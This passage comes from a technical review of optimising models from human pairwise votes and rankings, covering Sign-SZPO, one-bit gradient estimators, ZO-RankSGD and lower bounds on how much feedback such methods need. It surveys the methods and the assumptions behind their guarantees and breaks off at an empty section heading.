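A link that is steeper at zero reduces the number of votes needed. Doubling σ′(0) cuts the number required for the same second term to a quarter. Zhang and Ying point out that a developer can make the link steeper by asking several raters about the same pair of batches and taking their majority. But steep links are also more curved, which can increase ε_D*. In the 60/40 example, having a large panel vote on each single pair would raise the worse version's share from 57% to 60%. The additional votes should therefore go to new pairs.

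With d = 100, H = 20 and a gradient length of about 0.32, and ignoring all constants and logarithms, Sign-SZPO needs 20,000 steps with a million votes each, or 20 billion votes in total, compared with 8 × 10²⁴ for the inverse-link method. However, each vote must compare two batches of 400 million outputs. The theorem avoids the enormous panels by assuming that a rater can average a batch of that size, which no human could do.

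A developer also can't calculate the best μ without knowing the link function and ε_D*. Zhang and Ying offer a substitute that uses only known quantities, setting μ² proportional to max(1/√N, H/√D)/d. When the developer compares single outputs (D = 1), the guarantee no longer ensures a small gradient, however many steps or votes the developer adds.

### Experiments with simulated raters

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which earn rewards mainly for moving forward. The controllers had about 6,000 parameters and were first trained to imitate 30 expert runs. At each of 1,000 steps, every method collected a pair of runs, and 101 simulated raters voted between them. The votes followed either a logistic or a linear link, but the methods that need a link function always assumed the logistic one. The figures are average total rewards over 50 repetitions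 of training, with the paper's confidence intervals.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 ± 96 | 1,542 ± 107 | 3,055 ± 90 | 3,006 ± 94 |
| Inverse-link method | 1,734 ± 73 | 1,346 ± 44 | 3,079 ± 86 | 2,831 ± 101 |
| Evolutionary search | 169 ± 36 | 224 ± 40 | 1,858 ± 131 | 1,443 ± 115 |
| Online DPO | 537 ± 45 | 305 ± 51 | 1,250 ± 46 | 1,213 ± 35 |
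| Reward model with PPO | 9 ± 78 | −37 ± 57 | 195 ± 27 | 195 ± 26 |

When the assumed link was right, the inverse-link method did somewhat better than Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah and about equally well on Hopper. When the link was wrong, its score fell by 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying explain that the inverse-link method usually moved in the right direction, but the wrong link distorted the length of its steps.

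The evolutionary search moved all the way to the perturbed controller whenever that controller won. Its much lower scores suggest that short steps matter, since they let later votes correct a mistake. The reward-model result is harder to interpret because that method used half its runs to train the reward model on behaviour from the starting controller.

Each training run used about 101,000 votes, or 17 per parameter, compared with ten million per parameter in the earlier GridWorld experiment. This was enough for several reasons. The robots' movements were mostly predictable, so running a controller once gave a good estimate of its quality. Zhang and Ying also scaled the raters' sensitivity so that typical differences in reward covered most of the link's useful range, which kept many votes well away from 50%. Finally, they passed the estimated directions to AdamW, a standard optimiser that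 averages past updates, though the theorem doesn't cover its use.

A smaller test on CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a cart, compared 1, 4, 16 and 64 runs per update. Training was much faster with more runs, as the theory predicts. But every version made 200 updates, so the 64-run version used 64 times as much data as the single-run version. The test therefore doesn't contradict the search experiment, where the total number of comparisons was fixed.

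The robot tests used D = 1, so they show that batches can be unnecessary when outcomes are predictable. They don't show whether batch voting works when outcomes are unpredictable. A GridWorld test added random movements and pooled votes from 100 raters on 1,000 routes per update, again with D = 1. Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best methods under logistic votes and learned faster than the inverse-link method under linear votes. However, ε_D* is zero under a linear link even for single outputs, so the linear runs could not produce the failure in the 60/40 example. Zhang and Ying describe their experiments as proof of concept rather than validation with human raters.

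## Recovering a direction from yes/no answers and rankings

Sign-SZPO collects an answer about one random direction, takes a step and discards the answer. A developer can instead keep the model fixed, collect answers about many directions, and work out which gradient would explain them. Signal-processing engineers already had tools for a similar problem, because the cheapest sensors also return only one bit per measurement.

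### What a single answer reveals

A developer chooses a direction v, and a rater compares the current model, with parameters θ, to a version with parameters θ + μv. If μ is small, a correct answer gives the sign of ⟨g, v⟩, where g is the gradient. The sign shows whether g lies within 90 degrees of v, which rules out half of the directions g could have.

In the earlier example with g = (3, 4), the gradient points 53 degrees away from the first parameter's axis. If raters prefer the versions moved along (1, 0) and (0, 1), both slopes are positive, so g lies between 0 and 90 degrees. If they also reject the version moved along (1, −1), the second slope is larger, so g lies between 45 and 90 degrees. Each further answer can narrow the range. With more than two parameters, the possible directions form a cone instead of a wedge.

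A gradient of (30, 40) would produce the same answers as (3, 4), so error-free yes/no answers can determine the gradient's direction to any precision, but not its length.

*One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2016) shows that yes/no answers can recover a vector's length if the threshold is shifted away from zero. For ratings, this would mean asking whether the perturbed version is better by at least a known amount τ. If the entries of v come from a standard normal distribution, the change in quality is normal with standard deviation μ‖g‖. About 16% of normal draws lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so if 16% of perturbed versions are better by at least half a point, μ‖g‖ is about half a point. Raters could answer this question by marking some outputs "much better", but the developer would need to know how large a difference they mean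 by that.

Vote shares near 50% can also indicate a short gradient, but converting them into a length requires a known link function, which these methods are designed to work without.

### Compressed sensing

Narrowing the cone takes many answers when d is large. Compressed sensing can reduce the number if most of the gradient's entries are close to zero. It recovers a list of d numbers from measurements, each of which is the inner product of the list with a known vector. This normally takes d measurements, but if only s of the numbers are nonzero, roughly s·log(d/s) random measurements are enough to identify them and their values.

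One-bit compressed sensing, which Boufounos and Baraniuk introduced in 2008, keeps only the sign of each measurement. A vote on a perturbed model is approximately such a measurement, with g as the unknown list and v as the known vector. Knudson and colleagues cite a proof that, with n error-free answers, no recovery method can make the worst-case error in the direction shrink faster than s/n.

### The one-bit gradient estimator

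Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, apply this to optimisation. One of their motivating examples is an exoskeleton that helps people walk. Wearers struggle to put a number on their comfort, but they can usually say which of two settings is more comfortable. The estimator works as follows:

1. Draw n random directions v₁, …, vₙ of length one.
2. For each direction, ask for one vote between θ and θ + μvᵢ. Set yᵢ = 1 if the perturbed version wins and yᵢ = −1 if it loses.
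3. Find the vector u that maximises the sum of yᵢ⟨vᵢ, u⟩, subject to two limits: the length of u is at most 1, and the absolute values of its entries add up to at most √s.

The sum is large when u agrees with most of the votes. A wrong vote only lowers the sum for the true direction. If u had to agree with every vote, one wrong vote would rule that direction out.

Vectors with few large entries meet the second limit more easily. Both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have length one, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 1 and 2 respectively, and 2 is √4. The number s is therefore roughly the number of parameters that matter. Cai and colleagues call a gradient compressible if it meets this limit after scaling to length one, so its other entries can be small rather than exactly zero.

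The third step starts with the sum of the winning directions and the reversed losing directions. Without the second limit, the solution is this sum scaled to length one, which is the average winning direction from the previous section. With the limit, finding the solution means subtracting the same amount from the absolute value of every entry in the sum, setting an entry to zero if its absolute value would fall below zero, and then rescaling.

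Here is an example with four parameters, where only the first one affects quality, so g points along (1, 0, 0, 0). A rater answers correctly about four directions:

| Direction | Vote | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | wins | (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.2) |
| (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4) | loses | (0.4, −0.8, −0.2, −0.4) |
| (0.4, −0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | wins | (0.4, −0.2, 0.8, 0.4) |
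| (−0.2, −0.4, −0.4, 0.8) | loses | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, −0.8) |

The contributions sum to (1.8, −0.2, 0.6, −0.6), which is 26 degrees from g. The first entry has the same sign in every contribution, so these entries add up, while the others partly cancel. Setting s = 2 subtracts 0.2 from each absolute value, leaving (1.6, 0, 0.4, −0.4), which is 19 degrees from g. Setting s = 1 leaves only the first entry and recovers g exactly.

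With so few answers, one mistake makes the estimate much worse. The plain sum is 46 degrees from g if the rater gets the last direction wrong, and 84 degrees if the rater gets the first one wrong. The sum gives every vote equal weight, even votes on directions that barely affect quality.

### How many comparisons it takes

The same mechanism works at a larger scale. One of Cai and colleagues' simulations had 500 parameters, of which 20 mattered, and used 1,565 comparisons for each gradient estimate, with a fifth of the votes wrong. Suppose the 20 slopes are equal, and the directions are scaled so that their entries have a standard deviation of one. In the average winning direction, each of the 20 relevant entries is then about 0.11, and every entry has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.025. Together, the 500 errors put the plain average about 50 degrees from g. The largest error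 among the 480 irrelevant entries is usually around 0.08, so shrinking every entry towards zero by about that much removes nearly all the irrelevant entries and keeps most of the relevant ones.

This also explains why the number of comparisons grows so slowly with d. Adding irrelevant parameters matters mainly because it raises the largest error, and the largest of many normally distributed errors grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

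Let ε be the permitted distance between the estimate and the gradient after scaling both to length one, which is roughly the angle between them in radians. Suppose each vote is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate is within ε if n is at least of order

s·log(2d/s) / (ε⁴δ²).

With d = 500 parameters, of which s = 20 matter, the factor s·log(2d/s) is 78, compared with 347 if all 500 matter. The reduction is much larger for big models. With a billion parameters, of which a thousand matter, the factor is about 14,500 instead of 690 million.

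The number of comparisons needed grows with 1/ε⁴. The convergence proof for the whole optimiser assumes that V has no local peaks below its maximum, and requires ε to be less than half the ratio of V's weakest curvature to its strongest. If that ratio is one to ten, ε must be below 0.05, which multiplies the number of comparisons by at least 160,000. The simulation would then need about 140 million comparisons per step, times an unspecified constant, instead of 1,565. The bound is probably loose. For a plain average of the votes, the number of comparisons grows only with 1/ε², although it also grows in proportion to d.

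### How many wrong answers it tolerates

Any error rate below 50% is tolerable in principle, but the number of votes needed is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the gap between the error rate and 50%. This factor is about 11 when 20% of votes are wrong and 100 when 40% are wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 parameters, the better version got 50.08% of the votes, so the factor is about 1.6 million.

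The proof also assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on how close the two versions are. A tiny perturbation then removes the effect of curvature without making errors more common, so the theorem uses a very small μ, proportional to 1/√d. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to errors that become more common as the difference shrinks, which is how votes behave under the Bradley-Terry model. When they simulated such errors, they used perturbations more than a thousand times larger than in the runs with a constant error rate.

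Most votes must also favour the version with the higher V, which isn't guaranteed when raters compare single outputs, as in the earlier 60/40 example.

### Turning directions into steps

Cai and colleagues combine the estimator with an optimiser called SCOBO, which moves a chosen distance along each estimated direction. Because the votes don't measure the gradient's length, the steps don't shrink automatically near the maximum. Small steps are accurate but slow, so Cai and colleagues offer a line search as an alternative. It compares a step with one twice as long 40 times, and keeps doubling while the longer step wins a majority, even by 21 votes to 19.

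SCOBO was tested on two artificial functions, once with a constant 20% error rate and once with an error rate that depended on the difference between the two values being compared. In one function the 20 relevant parameters stayed the same, and in the other they changed as the optimiser moved. SCOBO came close to the optimum in all four tests, including one where more than 40% of votes near the optimum were wrong. SignOPT, an earlier method that averages signs over 200 random directions, made slightly faster early progress when the relevant parameters were fixed, but failed when they changed. A method that searched one parameter at a time failed when the error rate was a constant 20%.

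SCOBO also trained controllers with 16 to 102 parameters for three simulated robots, and eventually passed the standard reward threshold on each. For HalfCheetah, Cai and colleagues report that SCOBO used about 400,000 bits of feedback, while established methods that receive numerical rewards used roughly 3.2 million. But they count each reward as 32 bits, so the established methods needed only about 100,000 rewards, a quarter of the number of queries SCOBO needed. For human feedback, the number of queries is the better measure of effort, because raters take time over each judgement regardless of how many bits it contains.

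### Is the gradient really sparse?

The reduction from d to s·log(d/s) requires the gradient to be compressible, which is a demanding condition. If ten of 1,000 parameters have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0.01, the smallest s that satisfies the limit is about 39. If the other slopes are 0.1 instead, s rises to about 600, even though the ten large slopes still account for half of the gradient's squared length. A gradient whose entries follow a bell curve has an s of about 0.64d, so there is almost no reduction.

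Compressibility also depends on the coordinates used for the parameters. If quality depends only on the sum of all the parameters, for example, it varies along a single direction, yet every slope is the same and s equals d. Cai and colleagues mention this kind of hidden low-dimensional structure as an alternative assumption, but their estimator relies on sparsity in the original coordinates. The estimator also needs the gradient to be compressible at every point the optimiser visits, not just at the start.

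The SCOBO paper cites hyperparameter tuning, combinatorial optimisation and engineering simulations as evidence that objectives have such structure. None of these involves human ratings of a generative model. The paper's robot experiments don't support the premise either. It describes these problems as having no obvious low-dimensional structure, and it sets s to 5 out of 16 parameters, 16 out of 22 and 50 out of 102. A broad range of values of s worked. These results show that the estimator can work without much sparsity, but they don't show that sparsity reduced the number of votes needed.

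If the developer assumes the true direction is sparse and it isn't, the direction violates the second limit, so the estimate stays wrong however many votes the developer collects. Tang, Rybin and Chang removed this limit when they tested SCOBO as a baseline for their own method, because it made results worse on problems that weren't sparse.

A developer could check the assumption by fitting the direction to part of the votes, using several values of s, and seeing which value predicts the rest best. But when votes are close to coin tosses, this check could need as many votes as the estimate.

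### From a ranking to a direction

So far each question has involved two versions of the model. A rater could instead rank several outputs at once, which provides many comparisons from few outputs. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) uses such rankings in a method called ZO-RankSGD. The method perturbs the model in m random directions and has a rater put the best k results in order. For every pair whose order is known, it subtracts the direction that produced the lower-ranked result from the one that produced the higher-ranked result. It then averages these differences to estimate the improvement direction.

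With three perturbations and the ranking A, B, C, the known pairs are A over B, A over C and B over C. The differences add up to

(v_A − v_B) + (v_A − v_C) + (v_B − v_C) = 2v_A − 2v_C,

which the method divides by three. The middle version cancels out. With a full ranking of six versions, the weights are 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, divided by the 15 pairs. If the rater ranks only the best two of six, those two get weights of 5 and 3, and the other four get −2 each, divided by nine. The estimator doesn't assume sparsity or solve an optimisation problem.

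On average, the estimate is the same as from a single comparison, but it varies less from one round to the next. The variation falls by less than the number of pairs suggests, because pairs that share a version also share its random direction. Naming the best of 100 versions gives 99 pairs, but the winner's direction appears in all of them, so its randomness never averages out. A full ranking of ten versions gives only 45 pairs but performed better in Tang and colleagues' simulations. Ranking five robot controllers gives ten overlapping comparisons. For similar reasons, it worked better than four separate comparisons but worse than ten.

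Tang and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient length over T rounds falls in proportion to √(d/T) for any smooth objective, including one with many peaks. The proof assumes that rankings contain no mistakes, so in theory the perturbation size μ should shrink as training gets longer. For practical use, they advise keeping μ small but large enough for people to see a difference.

In simulations with 100 and 10,000 parameters, ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as a method that received the actual values. This suggests that discarding the sizes of the differences may lose little information, at least when the rankings are always correct.

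### The trial with human rankings

Tang and colleagues also tried ZO-RankSGD with human feedback on images from the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion. They left the generator's parameters unchanged and adjusted the random noise it starts from, which they describe as 576 numbers. A small change in the noise usually changes the image only slightly, so the noise can take the place of θ.

Each round showed six images. In some rounds, the rater ranked the best ones, choosing how many to rank. In others, the rater only picked a favourite among images produced by steps of different lengths. A run lasted 10 to 20 rounds, or about 60 to 120 images.

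The researchers rated the images themselves and don't say how many of them took part. They measured no outcome, and instead show pictures from before and after, with comments that the hands and eyes look more accurate or that a missing glass of orange juice has appeared. They also compared the results with images optimised for 50 rounds using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and found some of the CLIP-optimised images worse than the originals. No outside raters judged the images blind.

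Even if the final images are better, the estimated directions may not be the reason. For this trial, Tang and colleagues changed the algorithm to keep the best image found so far, including images generated only to estimate a direction. Someone who picks a favourite from 100 random variations will also usually end up with a better picture. The starting images had already been picked this way from a small set, but Tang and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with random search over the same number of images.

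A few rounds may also provide little information about the gradient's direction. Ranking six perturbations gives information about only five independent differences between them. In 576 dimensions, the best combination of those five is typically about 85 degrees from the gradient. Moving in that direction could still bring improvement, but progress would be slow.

### When rankings beat signs

ZO-RankSGD compares versions that have moved in different directions, so curvature can distort its estimate of the best direction. One version may beat another because the slope is steeper in its direction, or because V bends downwards less sharply there. Pan and colleagues study rankings that include both θ + μv and θ − μv for each direction, and show how to extract information that curvature cannot distort.

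Take two directions, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with μ = 1 for simplicity. Suppose the rater ranks the four versions, from best to worst, as

+v₂, +v₁, −v₁, −v₂.

Each positive version beats its opposite, so both slopes are positive. Votes within the two pairs show only this, so g could still point anywhere between 0 and 90 degrees.

Now let E₁ and E₂ be the contributions of curvature along the two directions. Each is the same at both ends of its pair. Since +v₂ beats +v₁, g₂ + E₂ is greater than g₁ + E₁. Since −v₂ loses to −v₁, −g₂ + E₂ is less than −g₁ + E₁. Rearranging the two inequalities gives

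g₂ − g₁ > E₁ − E₂ and g₂ − g₁ > E₂ − E₁.

One of the right-hand sides is zero or positive, so g₂ must be greater than g₁. The same four outputs now confine the direction of g to between 45 and 90 degrees, even if the developer knows nothing about the curvature.

This works because the order of the two directions reverses between the positive and negative sides, as it does with g = (3, 4) and no curvature. If V also bends downwards along v₂, so that E₂ = −2, the four versions change quality by 2, 3, −3 and −6 in the order listed above. The v₁ version is then better on both sides. Because the ranking shows no reversal, the developer learns nothing from it beyond the two signs, but isn't misled either.

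Pan and colleagues calculate how many outputs it takes to find g to within an angle of ε radians in a single round, meaning that the developer chooses all the perturbations before seeing any results. Signs alone take on the order of d/ε outputs. Reversals in a full ranking reduce this to about

d + √(d/ε),

up to logarithmic factors. The difference is enormous at high precision and modest otherwise. The table ignores constants and logarithms. The last column adds the minimum number of pairwise votes needed to sort that many outputs.

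| | Outputs, signs only | Votes, signs only | Outputs, full ranking | Votes to sort the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | about 9,500 |
| d = 10,000, ε = 0.0001 | 100 million | 50 million | 20,000 | about 257,000 |

In the first row, the ranking needs about a ninth as many outputs but nearly twice as many votes. Since votes are usually the main cost, signs would probably be cheaper at this precision. In the second row, the ranking needs fewer outputs and fewer votes, but the error of 0.0001 radians, less than a hundredth of a degree, is far smaller than an optimiser needs. It can make progress with an estimate 80 degrees off. The ranking is also impractical because nobody can rank 1,100 outputs in one sitting.

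### The condition on curvature

The lower figure holds only if curvature is similar in all directions. Among all versions at distance μ from the current model, the largest and smallest contributions of curvature to quality must differ by at most cε/√d times μ‖g‖, where c is a small unspecified constant and μ‖g‖ is the gain that the slope gives for a move straight uphill. Curvature that is equal in every direction has no effect, however strong it is.

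For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.3% even if c is one, so if a move straight uphill would gain 0.1 points out of seven, curvature may vary between directions by only about 0.0003 points. The developer cannot check this from the rankings. Pan and colleagues also prove that without any limit on curvature, full rankings have no advantage in the worst case, even if V's strongest curvature is only slightly greater than its weakest.

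A smaller μ helps because the effect of curvature shrinks faster than the effect of the slope, but it also makes ranking mistakes more common.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on two regression problems, with six and nine parameters, using error-free rankings produced by a computer. After 16 rounds of feedback, the optimisation gaps with reversals were 17.5% and 41.7% of those with signs alone, and 37.8% and 66.7% of those with a version of ZO-RankSGD. When they limited only the number of outputs, two older methods did better than rankings but took between 54 and 340 rounds. Rankings are therefore most useful when each round is slow, such as when a developer must send every batch to a team of raters. Predictions on new data did not improve by a comparable amount.

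### Mistaken rankings

The main theorem assumes that every ranking is correct. Pan and colleagues' method requires a direction to satisfy all the constraints, so one wrongly ordered pair can exclude the true gradient. If the rater in the two-direction example put −v₁ above +v₁, the method would estimate the first slope as negative. Cai and colleagues' estimator would lose only some accuracy, because it maximises agreement with the votes instead of requiring it.

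An extension allows for errors in the scores that underlie a ranking, but only if no error exceeds a bound that the developer supplies. It is as efficient as the original method only if the errors are tiny. In the example with 1,000 parameters, the largest permitted error is about 0.0001 points out of seven, again taking c to be one. Individual ratings in the earlier examples had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the developer would have to average about 200 million ratings per output just to reduce the standard deviation to 0.0001 points, and normally distributed errors would still sometimes exceed the bound. The extension also assumes that all the judgements fit into one consistent order, so it doesn't cover the loops that majority votes can produce.

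In a test on two classification problems, the version that assumed no errors excluded the true gradient in 13 of 256 cases. The version with an error allowance kept it in all 256, but the largest simulated score error was only 0.00001. These results support the method for nearly exact computer-generated rankings, but not for human rankings.

ZO-RankSGD has no guarantee when rankings contain mistakes, but it averages over pairs, so one wrong ordering cannot rule anything out. Tang and colleagues tested it by adding normally distributed errors to the true values before ranking them. It did about as well as a method that used the noisy values directly, and better on one of two test functions. Tang and colleagues suggest that ranks may vary less than values when the noise is mild, and leave the theory of noisy rankings to future work.

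## What convergence guarantees promise and the least feedback any method needs

The convergence theorem for ZO-RankSGD covers only error-free rankings, although people make mistakes when they rank. Other theorems in this field also cover fewer cases than they appear to, and they exclude different cases, so readers can't compare their published rates directly.

### How to read a guarantee

Zhang and Ying prove that their inverse-link method reaches a stationary point, which need not be the best setting. They expect it to reach the best setting if V is concave or satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, but call such assumptions questionable in practice. The condition requires the squared gradient length to be at least 2τ times the gap between V and its maximum, for some positive constant τ. Even then, V can be far below its maximum when the gradient is small. If the gradient has length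 0.1, the gap is at most 0.05 when τ is 0.1, but can be as large as 5 when τ is 0.001.

Their theorem also bounds an average over runs, as does the one for Sign-SZPO. If the gradient length averages 0.1, nine runs in ten might reach 0.01 while the tenth is stuck at 0.9. A developer who can do only one run would prefer a high-probability guarantee. The average implies one, because a positive quantity exceeds a hundred times its average at most 1% of the time. But guaranteeing a length below 0.1 with 99% probability this way requires an average of 0.001. If the number of votes grows with the sixth power of the accuracy, that takes a trillion times as many votes as an average of 0.1.

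Both theorems cover a model drawn at random from the training run, not the one training ends with. For the inverse-link method, every step is equally likely to be drawn. For Sign-SZPO, Zhang and Ying make the chance proportional to the step size, which falls like 1/√t, so half of the draws come from the first quarter of training. No developer would choose a model this way, and Zhang and Ying themselves report the final policy in their experiments. Tang and colleagues' theorem for ZO-RankSGD bounds the smallest gradient in the run, which is even harder to use because developers can't tell from rankings which step had it.

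In many theorems, the step size and the perturbation size μ also depend on constants that a developer doesn't know, such as the smoothness constant L. Adaptive methods adjust to some of these constants during the run, but they usually need some extra feedback.

### The main theorems on one yardstick

We can compare how much feedback the methods need by giving them all the same target, an expected gradient length of at most ε. The inverse-link theorem bounds the squared length, so we replace ε with ε² in its total of d⁸H³/ε⁵ votes. The total becomes d⁸H³/ε¹⁰, and halving ε multiplies it by 1,024.

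For Sign-SZPO, the distinguishability ε_D* is at most of order H/√D. The three terms of the bound are then √(dH/T), √d/N^(1/4) and √(dH)/D^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting each of them to ε gives

T = dH/ε², N = d²/ε⁴, D = d²H²/ε⁴.

With N votes at each of T steps, the total is TN = d³H/ε⁶ votes. Each vote compares two batches of D outputs, so the models have to generate about 2TND = 2d⁵H³/ε¹⁰ outputs.

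The inverse-link method needs far fewer outputs than Sign-SZPO, about d⁴H³/ε⁶, but d⁴/ε⁴ raters have to judge each pair. If effort is measured by the total amount people read, it grows with 1/ε¹⁰ for both methods, and Sign-SZPO requires less by a factor of d³.

Scores need fewer evaluations in theory, especially if both evaluations share their random errors, because μ can then be tiny. Let s² be the variance of the gradient from one random draw to the next. Once the true gradient is small, an estimate from one random direction has an expected squared error of about ds². While the gradient is longer than ε, each step with step size ε²/(Lds²) raises V by at least about ε⁴/(2Lds²), by the earlier formula for the gain from a step. Since V can rise by at most H in total, there can be at most 2LHds²/ε⁴ such steps. For fixed H, the number of evaluations therefore grows like d/ε⁴.

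Each human rating has a new error, so μ can't be tiny. Keeping the smoothing bias below ε requires a μ of about ε/L, and rating noise with standard deviation σ then adds d²σ²L²/(2ε²) to the squared error. Replacing ds² with this term gives a total of order Hd²/ε⁶. The new errors therefore multiply the total by d/ε², which is 10,000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

The table collects these results for a smooth V that may have many peaks. It leaves out logarithms and constants such as L and σ. The last column uses d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1.

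| Method | Assumption about the feedback | Judgements | Outputs | Judgements in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point scores | Exact values of V | Hd/ε² | None sampled | 200,000 |
| Two-point scores | Both scores share their errors | Hd/ε⁴ | Hd/ε⁴ | 20 million |
| Two-point scores | Fresh errors in every score | Hd²/ε⁶ | Hd²/ε⁶ | 200 billion |
| ZO-RankSGD | Error-free rankings by V | d/ε² rankings | None sampled | 10,000 rankings |
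| Sign-SZPO | Noisy votes on batches, unknown link | d³H/ε⁶ | d⁵H³/ε¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Inverse-link method | Noisy votes on single outputs, known link | d⁸H³/ε¹⁰ | d⁴H³/ε⁶ | 8 × 10²⁹ |

Differences of a few powers of ten between rows may come from the proofs rather than the methods. The growth with 1/ε is more informative because it shows how quickly the amount of feedback needed rises for the last improvements.

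Wang and colleagues' analysis of noisy pairwise comparisons has no row in the table because noise keeps its bound from shrinking to zero, however many steps the method takes. The last inequality in the proof also contains a term proportional to Lμ, which the stated theorem omits. The theorem requires μ to be constant, so this term doesn't shrink as T grows. Even without noise, therefore, the proof doesn't show that the gradient shrinks to zero.

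A smaller μ would reduce that term but increase another in the same inequality, 4σ_f/μ, where σ_f measures the noise in the value of the objective. The sum of the two terms is smallest at μ = 2√(σ_f/L), where it equals 4√(Lσ_f). The proof multiplies this sum by roughly √(πd/2) for a direction drawn from the sphere. With d = 100, L = 1 and σ_f = 0.01, the bound on the gradient length cannot fall below about 5.

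The method may do much better, as its progress in simulation suggests. That progress kept slowing, and Wang and colleagues say this is because each estimate keeps the same length while the average estimate shrinks to zero.

### Why noisy votes become expensive

The table shows how much feedback is enough for particular methods. A lower bound is the least feedback that any method needs, including methods not yet invented.

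*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proves such bounds for a V with a single peak that curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Its examples of people giving this kind of feedback are fittings for glasses and hearing aids, where the wearer repeatedly answers "better or worse?".

The proof uses round hills, each with its peak at a different corner of a small box. There are at least 2^(d/8) possible corners. The method is given the hill's shape and has to find the corner, which takes about d/8 bits of information. A vote that is right with probability 1/2 + m carries at most about 2.9m² bits when m is small. If votes are right 52.5% of the time, one bit takes about 550 votes. At 50.08%, the figure from the earlier example with 1,000 parameters, it takes about 540,000. The total number of votes must therefore grow at least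 in proportion to d/m².

A smaller box brings the peaks closer together. The method then has to find the maximum more precisely, and it has to do so with smaller differences in quality. Suppose, as in Saha and colleagues' analysis, that a quality difference Δ moves a vote away from 50% in proportion to Δ^p. To bring V within Δ of its maximum, any method then needs at least of order

d/Δ^(2p)

votes. For p = 1, which includes the logistic link, reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many votes. For p = 3, it takes a million times as many. If the error rate stays the same however close the two versions are, p is zero and the cost grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ. This is the error model in Cai and colleagues' main theorem.

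Raters could also fall between these cases. Jamieson and colleagues show that p can be anywhere between 0 and 1 if people's private errors have a sharp spike at zero, so that most are tiny. Such raters would notice small differences more often than the logistic link implies.

For scores with independent errors, the lower bound is of order dσ²/Δ², so it grows with accuracy at the same rate as the bound for votes with p = 1. Replacing scores with votes loses information but doesn't change this rate. With noisy gradients instead of noisy scores, however, the amount of feedback needed on these problems grows only like 1/Δ.

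Jamieson and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts one parameter at a time, using repeated comparisons to search for the best value. It works with high probability without knowing p. When p = 1, it needs on the order of d³/Δ² votes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number grows as slowly as possible with the required accuracy, but it is d² times the lower bound.

On these hills, a gradient length of ε corresponds to a gap proportional to ε². The lower bound for logistic votes is therefore of order d/ε⁴, which is a million votes when d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. A method that works for every smooth V must also work on these hills, so allowing more peaks can't make the problem easier.

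The expression d/ε⁴ also appears in the table for scores with shared errors, but this doesn't mean those methods are optimal. Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing their bounds with results for shared errors, because the feedback differs in kind.

The bound also applies only to methods that stay inside the box, so, as Richtárik and Mahran (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, it doesn't directly cover methods that can compare any two settings. Far from the box, the hills differ more in height, so votes there could reveal more about where the peak is. This is unlikely to help much with a language model, because distant parameter settings will usually produce nonsense and V won't keep the shape of a simple hill that far out.

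Jamieson and colleagues also assume that votes depend on V itself, so the lower bound does not account for the difficulty in the earlier 60/40 example.

### Comparisons that are always right

If comparisons are always correct, the one bit each provides is almost as useful as an exact value. Richtárik and Mahran prove this for smooth objectives without false peaks. They state the result for minimising a convex function, which is equivalent to maximising its negative.

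Let R be a bound on the distance from the starting point to a best setting, and let A = LR²/Δ, where Δ is the permitted gap from the maximum. Their method needs about d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods that see exact values also need about d√A evaluations when A is between 32 and d². Comparison methods can't do better than that, since anyone with two exact values can tell which is larger. Earlier comparison methods took about dA or d² comparisons.

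The difficulty was that the fastest gradient methods take steps in proportion to the gradient's length, which error-free comparisons can't reveal. Richtárik and Mahran use only its direction. At each iteration, their method:

1. Estimates the direction of the gradient. It compares tiny moves to find the sign of every slope, runs a tournament to find one of the steepest, and measures the other slopes relative to it by repeated halving.
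2. Searches along that direction for the best point.
3. Searches a plane through the starting point. One direction in the plane leads to the point just found, and the other is the sum of all the gradient directions so far.

The plane search makes the method fast, because it lets earlier directions inform the current step.

With d = 100 and A = 100, estimating a direction takes 2,179 comparisons, so estimating one in each of the method's 100 iterations takes about 218,000. The searches take even more in this example because the plane search must be extremely precise, but the number they take doesn't grow with d. When converted to the yardstick, the number of comparisons grows like d/ε for a V without false peaks and at least as fast as d/ε⁴ for logistic votes.

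The method depends heavily on correct comparisons. For A = 100, the plane search has to find a point whose quality is within about 5 × 10⁻²³ LR² of the best one. If LR² equals one unit of quality and votes follow the logistic link with γ = 1, it would take more than 10⁴⁵ votes to identify the better of two versions that differ by this amount with 95% confidence. Richtárik and Mahran warn that ordinary computer arithmetic may not be precise enough.

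They also extend the result to votes that are right with a known probability above one half, however close the versions are. The method repeats every comparison and takes the majority, which preserves the fast rate with high probability. This doesn't work when the probability of a correct vote approaches one half, because no fixed number of repetitions is enough for every comparison. They leave open how few comparisons that case requires. The method also needs L, R and the target accuracy in advance, and it has no test for whether it has reached the target.

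### Preferences without an underlying score

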